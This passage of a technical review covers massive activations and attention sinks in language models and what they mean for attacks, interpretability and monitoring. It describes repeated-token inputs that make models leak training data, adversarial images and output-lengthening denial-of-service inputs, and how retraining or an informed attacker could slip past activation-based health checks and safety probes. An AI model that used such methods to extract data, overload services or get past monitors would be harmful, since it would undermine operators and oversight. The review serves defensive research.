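Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, and $\delta$ limits how much the attention scores can differ. The repeated tokens cancel in the difference, so only the earlier text contributes, and its share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds in every layer, so in the limit the last token of the run has the same state it would have if it were the entire text.

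The scores determine how quickly this happens. If 10 tokens come before 1,000 repeats and all scores are equal, the earlier text gets 1% of the attention. If its scores are 5 higher than those of the repeats, it gets 60%. Yona and colleagues found that heads in LLaMA2's first layer give higher scores to tokens that differ from the current one, which would help explain why the failure takes hundreds or thousands of repeats.

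In LLaMA-1-7B, LLaMA2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, long runs of a repeated token activated the one or two early-layer neurons that increase the norm of the first token's hidden state. This took about nine times as many repeats in Llama-3 as in LLaMA-1. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the norm of the repeated tokens' hidden states as well. In LLaMA2-7B, the repeated tokens also drew about as much attention as a first token normally does.

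In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave five models 64-token sequences with no earlier text, not even a beginning-of-sequence token. When all 64 tokens were identical, Llama-3.2-3B had massive activations at every position. When the researchers inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations subsided after it, as expected if a second value vector had entered every later average. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B behaved similarly. In Mistral-7B v0.3 and Pythia-1B, the effect was weaker and depended more on the choice of tokens.

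These results also explain why Gu and colleagues found no sink when Llama models processed a single repeated token. If every token has the same constant key, attention spreads over all of them and none gets a large share. Kiya and colleagues, using the usual 30% threshold, found no first-token sinks in uniform sequences in any of the five models. Adding one different token raised the share of heads with such a sink to 68–80% in the two Llama models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) similarly reports that every position resembles a sink when Qwen3-4B or BLOOM processes repeated tokens.

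GPT2-XL behaves differently because its learned position vectors give identical words different value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that its first token remains a sink even in repeated text. When they swapped the first position vector with a later one, the sink moved to the later token.

### A patch and its side effects

Yona and colleagues proposed a patch for the neuron responsible for the extra sinks. The patch copies the neuron's value at the second token, which is normally small, to every later token, including those the model generates. The neuron's value at the first token is unchanged, so the model keeps its usual sink, but the neuron can't create others.

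In the examples they published, the patched LLaMA-1 went on repeating the word as instructed. They also measured how the patch changed scores on unrelated tests, in percentage points:

| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
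| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

These changes are small, and Yona and colleagues call them negligible. But Mistral scored lower on all five tests, so the patch may slightly impair that model. The table doesn't include Llama-3.

In LLaMA2-7B, the same neuron may also produce the second pair of massive activations, at the first full stop or newline. If so, the patch removes that pair too, and since the scores hardly changed, the model may be able to do without it as long as the first token keeps its own pair.

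Yona and colleagues found that some inputs without exact repetition activate the same neurons, but they didn't measure how often those inputs make a model leak training data. A filter that rejects long repetitions would be simpler than a patch, but it could miss these inputs.

### Why the output changes

The extra sinks might accompany the failure without causing it. The convergence proof doesn't depend on massive activations, so it would also apply to a model without them. If the last token's state is almost the same as it would be for a one-word text, the model will continue as if it had never been told to repeat the word.

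The model resumes repeating when the patch changes a single neuron, which is evidence that the sinks matter, but only from a few examples. Comparing many inputs with and without the patch would show how much of the failure depends on that neuron.

Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating some tokens doesn't produce sinks in LLaMA2, and that the first attention layer behaved as they describe only in that model. They can't explain how the extra sinks lead to leaked training data. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, and the output paraphrases a page in that data without copying it.

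In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied the leaks by giving LLaMA2-70B 500 instructions to repeat a token. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Some of the resulting text was memorized and some was meaningless. Memorized text followed a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token, but such a rise didn't always lead to a leak. A model in nearly the same state as after a single word would also be uncertain, since one word gives little information about what comes next. That could connect the two findings, but it doesn't explain why the model then reproduces training data instead of generating new text.

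### What a user can reach with text

Text alone can activate the neurons behind massive activations, as repeated tokens do. Unlike ablation, repeated tokens create additional massive activations and don't remove the ones the model depends on. Removing those through text would be harder, because almost any token produces them in first position and a chat service normally puts its own tokens before the user's text.

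The disturbance also lasts no longer than the conversation, because the input doesn't change the model's weights. The input affects people other than its author mainly when a model working for them reads it, for example on a web page.

Neither repeated-token study tested a model with gated attention or learned sinks, so these experiments can't show whether such models are less susceptible.

Images give an attacker finer control than text, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, altered images to create extra sinks in the answers of six models that process both images and text. The altered images increased hallucinated sentences by up to 10.9% and hallucinated words by up to 12.7%. The researchers located sinks by their high attention, so these results don't establish that massive activations were involved.

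Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget* that attention sinks can also help a planted trigger persist after a model has supposedly forgotten something. However, planting the trigger requires access to training.

### Do massive activations protect a model?

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations may also make a model harder to disturb. Their argument concerns the points at which neurons switch on or off. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when $w \cdot x + b$ is negative and passes the value on when it is positive, so its boundary is the set of states $x$ where the sum is exactly zero. A network of such neurons acts as a single linear function as long as a small change crosses no boundaries. Crossing one can change the network's behaviour more abruptly.

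The distance from a state to a neuron's boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For a neuron with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the state (1, −0.7) is only 0.04 from the boundary, so a tiny change could switch the neuron off. If the first entry is 1,000 instead of 1, the distance is about 599. In this way, a massive activation can push a state away from many boundaries at once.

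Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough value in the outlier dimension guarantees that a state is at least any chosen distance from every boundary. The proof assumes that every neuron gives enough weight to the outlier dimension, and it leaves out attention and normalization. Leaving out normalization is a serious omission for models like LLaMA2-7B, where RMSNorm gives every state a length of 64. No state can then be more than 64 away from a boundary through the origin, however large its outlier.

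Normalization could also reduce the effect of small disturbances. In the earlier example, the massive activations made the first token's other values about 80 times smaller after RMSNorm, and a small disturbance to those values would shrink by the same factor. In LLaMA2-7B, however, this would protect only the few tokens that have massive activations. Fahradyan and colleagues found very large values at every token in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models they measured, a pattern closer to the full column in the earlier grid than to the single cell.

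Researchers tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero in three models. ViT Tiny classifies images, the small GPT was trained on Shakespeare's works, and Pythia-160M is an ordinary small language model. The last column gives the number of boundaries that a small neighbourhood around the input crosses as it passes through the network.

| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Boundaries crossed |
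|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 4 | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |
| Small GPT | 4 | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Zeroing as many random activations lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points and consistency under attack by at most 2.1 points.

The drop in consistency could mean that the models lost a protection, or just that they were broken. Three points favour the first explanation. A broken model isn't necessarily inconsistent, since one that always predicted the same token would be perfectly consistent. Consistency also fell much more than accuracy, by a factor of 30 compared with 2.4 in the small GPT. Finally, the number of boundaries crossed rose.

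But a damaged model may also have several nearly tied predictions, so a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. The random control can't rule this out, because it leaves the model almost undamaged. A better control would damage some other part of the GPT until its accuracy also fell to 26%, and then measure consistency. Another test could compare ordinary models with equally accurate ones trained without massive activations. If massive activations protect a model, the models without them should be easier to disturb.

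The attack changed 93% of Pythia-160M's predictions even with the large activations in place, so any protection they provide must be weak at the tested attack strength. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, robustness increased during training at about the same time as the largest activations grew. That timing fits the theory, but many other things also change during training.

A defense against these attacks might not help against hostile text. In the language models, Fahradyan and colleagues made small changes directly to the token embeddings. A user can't do that through a text interface, because each token has a fixed embedding and changing a word replaces the whole vector.

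Sinks may still be useful as a defence. Su and colleagues describe methods that add special tokens to act as sinks and absorb adversarial noise.

### Very long outputs

Someone with text-only access can also overload a service without using outliers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *ThinkTrap* that certain inputs make models write extremely long answers. On a test server with 16 processors, a few such requests per minute cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal and made responses up to 100 times slower.

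The attack works because each generated token requires another pass through the model and takes up more memory. A patch to the sink neurons wouldn't prevent it. The service would instead need to limit each user's output and computing time, since capping the number of requests does little when one request can run for so long.

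## What outliers do to interpretability and monitoring

Researchers studying what a model represents and developers monitoring it in use both rely on measurements of its hidden states. A few extremely large values can dominate those measurements even when the model works normally.

### Similarity scores that depend on one dimension

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two hidden states resemble each other. It is a sum with one term per dimension:

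$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose that $u$ = (50, 1, 2, −1), with an outlier in the first dimension, and compare it with two other vectors:

| $v$ | Cosine with $u$ | Cosine without the outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (50, −1, −2, 1) | 0.995 | −1 |
| (5, 1, 2, −1) | 0.918 | 1 |

The vector (50, −1, −2, 1) is the opposite of $u$ in every ordinary dimension, yet it scores higher than (5, 1, 2, −1), which matches $u$ in all of them.

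Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity between random tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 model, one dimension accounts for 99.6% of that average. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions account for 97%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from any dimension is 3%.

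A large share isn't always harmful. If the outlier were 50 in every vector, all scores would be close to 1, but the differences between them would still reflect the other dimensions. Outliers do damage when they vary between tokens. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original scores.

The dimensions that dominate similarity don't necessarily dominate predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the output. This is consistent with the collapses described earlier, because the attention heads have already used the massive activations by the last layer.

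A simple correction is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting scores matched human judgments of word similarity, and standardization worked best. It also removed an apparent decline in quality in the last layers that earlier researchers had attributed to specialization. Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary too much.

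### Averages, lengths and steering vectors

Many methods average the hidden states of a text into one vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547 still contribute 26 and 15 to an average over 100 tokens. If every other state has a length of 38.4, as before, and these states point in unrelated directions, together they add a vector of length about 4 to the average. The averages of two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

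The larger massive activation's effect on a text's average hidden state also depends on the text's length. It contributes 131 to the average of a 20-token text but only 66 to that of a 40-token text. This can contaminate a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. They often compute one by subtracting the average state of one set of texts from that of another. If one set has 20-token texts and the other has 40-token texts, text length alone creates a difference of about 66 in this dimension, which is more than the magnitude of an entire ordinary state.

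Average vector lengths are just as misleading. Including the first token of a 100-token text raises the average from 38 to 68. A steering vector scaled to a fraction of that average would therefore be almost twice as strong as intended.

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, are vulnerable to outliers if they average those states. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested designs that average over all tokens and designs that use cosine similarity to compare a text with the average of each class, but did not examine outliers. A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt avoids the massive activations at the first token, but in models such as Mistral-7B, the last token may be a punctuation mark that also has massive activations.

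*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes how outliers can make distinct concepts look alike. One dimension holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and one holds 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen model, the directions for "ethics" and "moral", each computed as a difference of averages, had a cosine of 0.90. That is not unusually high for Qwen, where the 95th percentile was 0.995 for pairs of random directions drawn to have the same variances and correlations as real activations. The same percentile was 0.90 in Llama but only 0.26 in OLMo-3, which has no dominant dimension.

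The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations really use:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction. The ratio was 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, and standardizing each dimension raised it to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. If a single dimension with 59% of the variance were the only problem, the ratio could have been as high as 2.9. Several dimensions that spike together would explain the lower ratio, because they form one direction with more variance than any of them has alone.

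Standardization and other corrections for outliers can lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a model's refusal direction lies within the directions for moral concepts. After standardization, the share was 0.20, compared with 0.10 for control directions, which makes refusal look unusually related to morality. Removing the dimensions with the most variance instead gave a share of 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, which makes it look unusually unrelated. The recommended solution is to measure at a different token, such as the one just before the model's reply, where the outlier in Llama has little effect.

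### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. They usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the hidden states it reproduces, and a feature by how much the model's loss rises when they remove it.

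Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations distort both measures. In the middle layers of ten models, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is its share, the unexplained fraction $E$ splits into

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

The autoencoders reproduced the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. When $w$ is 0.999, the formula shrinks any error outside the main direction about a thousandfold. In Qwen2.5-7B, autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

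The importance ranking fails for a different reason. Suppose a state has a value of 100 along the main direction. One feature pointing that way can reconstruct it. So can two features at 45 degrees on either side, each with a strength of 70.7, because their sideways parts cancel. The standard autoencoder limits only the number of active features, so both solutions are equally good, and different training runs produce different ones. If a researcher removes one feature of the pair, the reconstruction has 50 along the main direction and an unwanted 50 sideways.

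The damage seems to come from removing the feature's sideways part. In four models, removing only that part caused 88% to 100% of the loss increase caused by removing the whole feature. This fits the earlier RMSNorm calculation, in which massive activations could shrink by 90% with almost no effect on the next block.

Such features look very important but are accidents of training. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, on average, in an autoencoder trained from another random seed. For 50 features picked at random, the figure was 19 to 27. Delisle and Tan tested several corrections:

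| Correction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out the first token | Main direction's share of variance falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but is still 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Leave out states of extreme length | In published Qwen autoencoders, the error outside the main direction falls from 92–220 times the total error to about 1.03 times |
| Train without the main direction, then add it back | Error outside the main direction falls by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in other models |
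| Rescale all main directions toward equal variance | Error outside the main direction falls by 39.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but total error rises 2.4-fold |
| Penalize large feature strengths | Share of top features that recur rises from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2 |

Dropping the first token is the most common precaution, but the Qwen result shows it can fail completely, presumably because that model also has massive activations at other tokens. None of the corrections makes autoencoders fully reproducible. Even without the main direction, only 44% to 68% of all features recur between runs, so massive activations explain the failure of the top-ranked features but not the general instability.

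The distortion also affects attempts to control a model. Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 top-ranked features and used them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the switch never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with the main direction, it succeeded in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. Trained classifiers were much less sensitive. On four text-classification tasks, training the autoencoder without the main direction changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model.

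*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that responds about as strongly to the special token that begins every text as it does to coffee, and a family of other features that reach their maximum only at that token. Someone who labels features by their strongest activations could easily misread these features.

### Whether outlier dimensions carry information

If outliers were only noise for the researcher, one could discard them without losing anything. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested this in eight small models that they had fine-tuned on five two-way classification tasks. They took the dimension with the highest variance and classified each example by whether its value in that dimension was above or below a threshold. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks:

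| Model | Whole model | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, one dimension of Pythia-410M matched the whole model's accuracy of 91.4%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, one dimension scored 47.7%, no better than guessing.

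These results come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show that the dimension held the information before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a two-way task pushes the two classes apart, and any dimension along which they move apart can separate them. In line with this, Rudman and colleagues found that several other dimensions could also separate the classes. On QNLI, BERT's largest outlier performed poorly alone, but its fifth-largest alone lost only 0.56% of the full model's accuracy.

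Last-layer outliers instead carry information about how common the next word is likely to be. When Macocco and colleagues set the 12 such dimensions of Llama3-8B to zero, next-token accuracy fell from 49.2% to 41.8%, and the number of different tokens the model predicted rose from 8,034 to 12,030. When they kept only those 12 dimensions, the model predicted 150 different tokens, mostly words and symbols such as "in", "and" and the comma. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B also have last-layer outliers, but lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without them. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the scores of candidate words largely cancel out.

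A dimension can hold a constant at one token and useful information at others, so neither result conflicts with the finding that massive activations are nearly constant. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports this pattern in dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B-it. For a biology question, the dimension's value, averaged over layers, was 2,048 at the special first token. The next highest values were at "The" (324), "biology" (147), "Energy" (139) and "Krebs" (138).

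Roh and colleagues conclude that the dimension registers the topic of a text. In biology questions, 84% of its 100 strongest activations were at biology terms, and in mathematics questions, 53% were at mathematical terms. But a dimension that responded to any content word would show much the same pattern, since most content words in a biology question are about biology. One of the strongest activations was also at the word "school".

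Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that RMSNorm turns the first token's state into nearly the same vector for every text, which leaves little variation to carry information.

Roh and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that remove a single dimension. They zeroed one dimension at a time, at every layer and token, and measured accuracy on 57 MMLU subjects. Removing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemma-2-2B-it's from 56.5% to 42.0%. They chose each subject's worst dimension from thousands using the same 50 questions on which they report accuracy. This exaggerates the drops, but chance selection can't plausibly explain a loss of 51 points. Because the test zeroes the dimension at every token, it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing the constant at the first token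 and how much comes from removing the dimension's values at other tokens.

### Massive activations as a health check

If a value hardly changes from text to text, a shift in it might signal a problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest massive activation at 2,556.8 ± 141.0 in LLaMA2-7B and −1,277.5 ± 14.6 in LLaMA2-13B. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's state in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and middle layers. A server could record such a value for every request and raise an alarm if it left its normal range, but no published study appears to have tested this.

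The check should easily detect the loss of a super weight. A 75% fall like the one in Llama-7B would be almost 14 standard deviations in LLaMA2-7B. A 10% fall would be harder to detect in LLaMA2-7B, where it is only 1.8 standard deviations, than in LLaMA2-13B, where it would be almost nine.

A better version is possible when every text starts with the same special token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer then depends on the weights alone and should be identical for every request, apart from rounding. (The standard deviation of 141 presumably reflects texts that began with different words.) Near 2,557, the BF16 format can represent only multiples of 16. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing how many requests a server processes together moved BF16 states at the last prompt token by about 0.5% to 1.3% of their length.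 Allowing for a few percent of variation would probably be enough.

If the whole state should be identical, a server need not check only its largest values. It could compare all 4,096 numbers with a stored copy, or run a fixed test prompt and compare the output, which would also cover the other tokens. Checking the massive activation has the advantage of needing only one number and no additional run of the model. Servers that cache the opening of a prompt would lose part of that advantage, because they compute the first token once and reuse it, so a later fault in the weights wouldn't show up until they recomputed it.

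A model can be broken even when its massive activation is normal. Llama-7B remained badly damaged after Yu and colleagues removed its super weight and restored the massive activation by hand, so a check of that activation would miss the damage. The check would also miss a fault that affects only later tokens or the blocks after the measurement.

Deliberate retraining could also go unnoticed. Ordinary instruction tuning left the massive activations of LLaMA2 and Mistral almost unchanged, so fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests might do the same. An attacker who knew about the check could keep the value in range. Even an intact model can deceive a user or follow a malicious instruction while its massive activations remain normal.

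Monitoring for massive activations can also raise false alarms. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama models to transcribe speech and found new attention sinks at tokens in the middle of the input, with massive activations in the same dimensions as the first token. A check that counted massive activations would flag this harmless change, while one that covered only the first token might not. Counting could still help detect long runs of a repeated token, which create massive activations at many positions in some Llama models.

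Existing monitors use related signals. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes Dr. DNA, which records the normal distributions and ranges of a model's activations and flags hardware faults that push values outside them. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a limit based on the inequality

$$|w \cdot x| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

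which says how large an output can be, given its weights $w$ and input $x$. Because the limit adjusts to each input, a massive activation at one token doesn't loosen it for the others, as it would a single limit for a whole layer. Like any upper limit, however, it can't detect a value that has become too small.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the proposal. It treats smooth change between neighbouring layers as normal and looks for disruptions, but it doesn't track the massive activations themselves. To detect altered safety training, a monitor must measure something related to safety. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures the distance between a model's activations for contrasting prompts. For harmful content, the separation was 1.32 standard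 deviations in Dolphin-2.9, a model with altered safety training, compared with more than 3.5 for a model that passes.

### Whether probes fail when the outliers change

Developers increasingly use probes to watch for harmful requests or deception while a model runs. They often train a probe once and keep using it unchanged after compressing or fine-tuning the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this practice with four safety-related probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

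| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weights quantized with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, SmoothQuant style | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

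*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that quantization alone had little effect on the performance of standard probes. But fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples to refuse harmful requests lowered their performance by 8.1 points.

Quantization therefore seems a minor risk for probes, but these experiments don't test what happens when outliers change. Only two of the methods in the table round activations to 8 bits, and both are designed to handle outlier features. The 8-bit bitsandbytes method is LLM.int8(), which keeps those features in 16 bits, and the other uses SmoothQuant-style scaling. No method in the table rounds activations to 4 bits, where outliers cause the most error. Duan also took each probe's input from the last token of the prompt, which usually isn't an attention sink.

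Fine-tuning is a greater danger because the model keeps working while the probe fails. The information usually remains, but in a slightly different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels.

When outliers exceed the number format's range, the model and the probe both fail. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in FP16, the activations overflowed, and every stored value from the middle layer onward was NaN, the code for an undefined result. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater than a number returns false, so an alarm set to trigger when a monitor's score exceeds a threshold would not go off unless the developer had added a separate check for NaN.

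Khatri found that probes were very stable in numerical formats that could hold the activations. Changing the precision or the number of requests processed together altered only 0.076% of their verdicts at the end of the prompt. During generation, the same changes sometimes led the model to write different words, and in those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a probe on a model that has lost its massive activations. The result would matter little for LLaMA2-7B, which stops producing usable text without them. Gemma-2-9B would make a more informative test because it largely keeps working when its massive activations are set to zero. If a probe trained on the intact model failed after that change, a fault in the outliers could disable the monitor while the model kept running.
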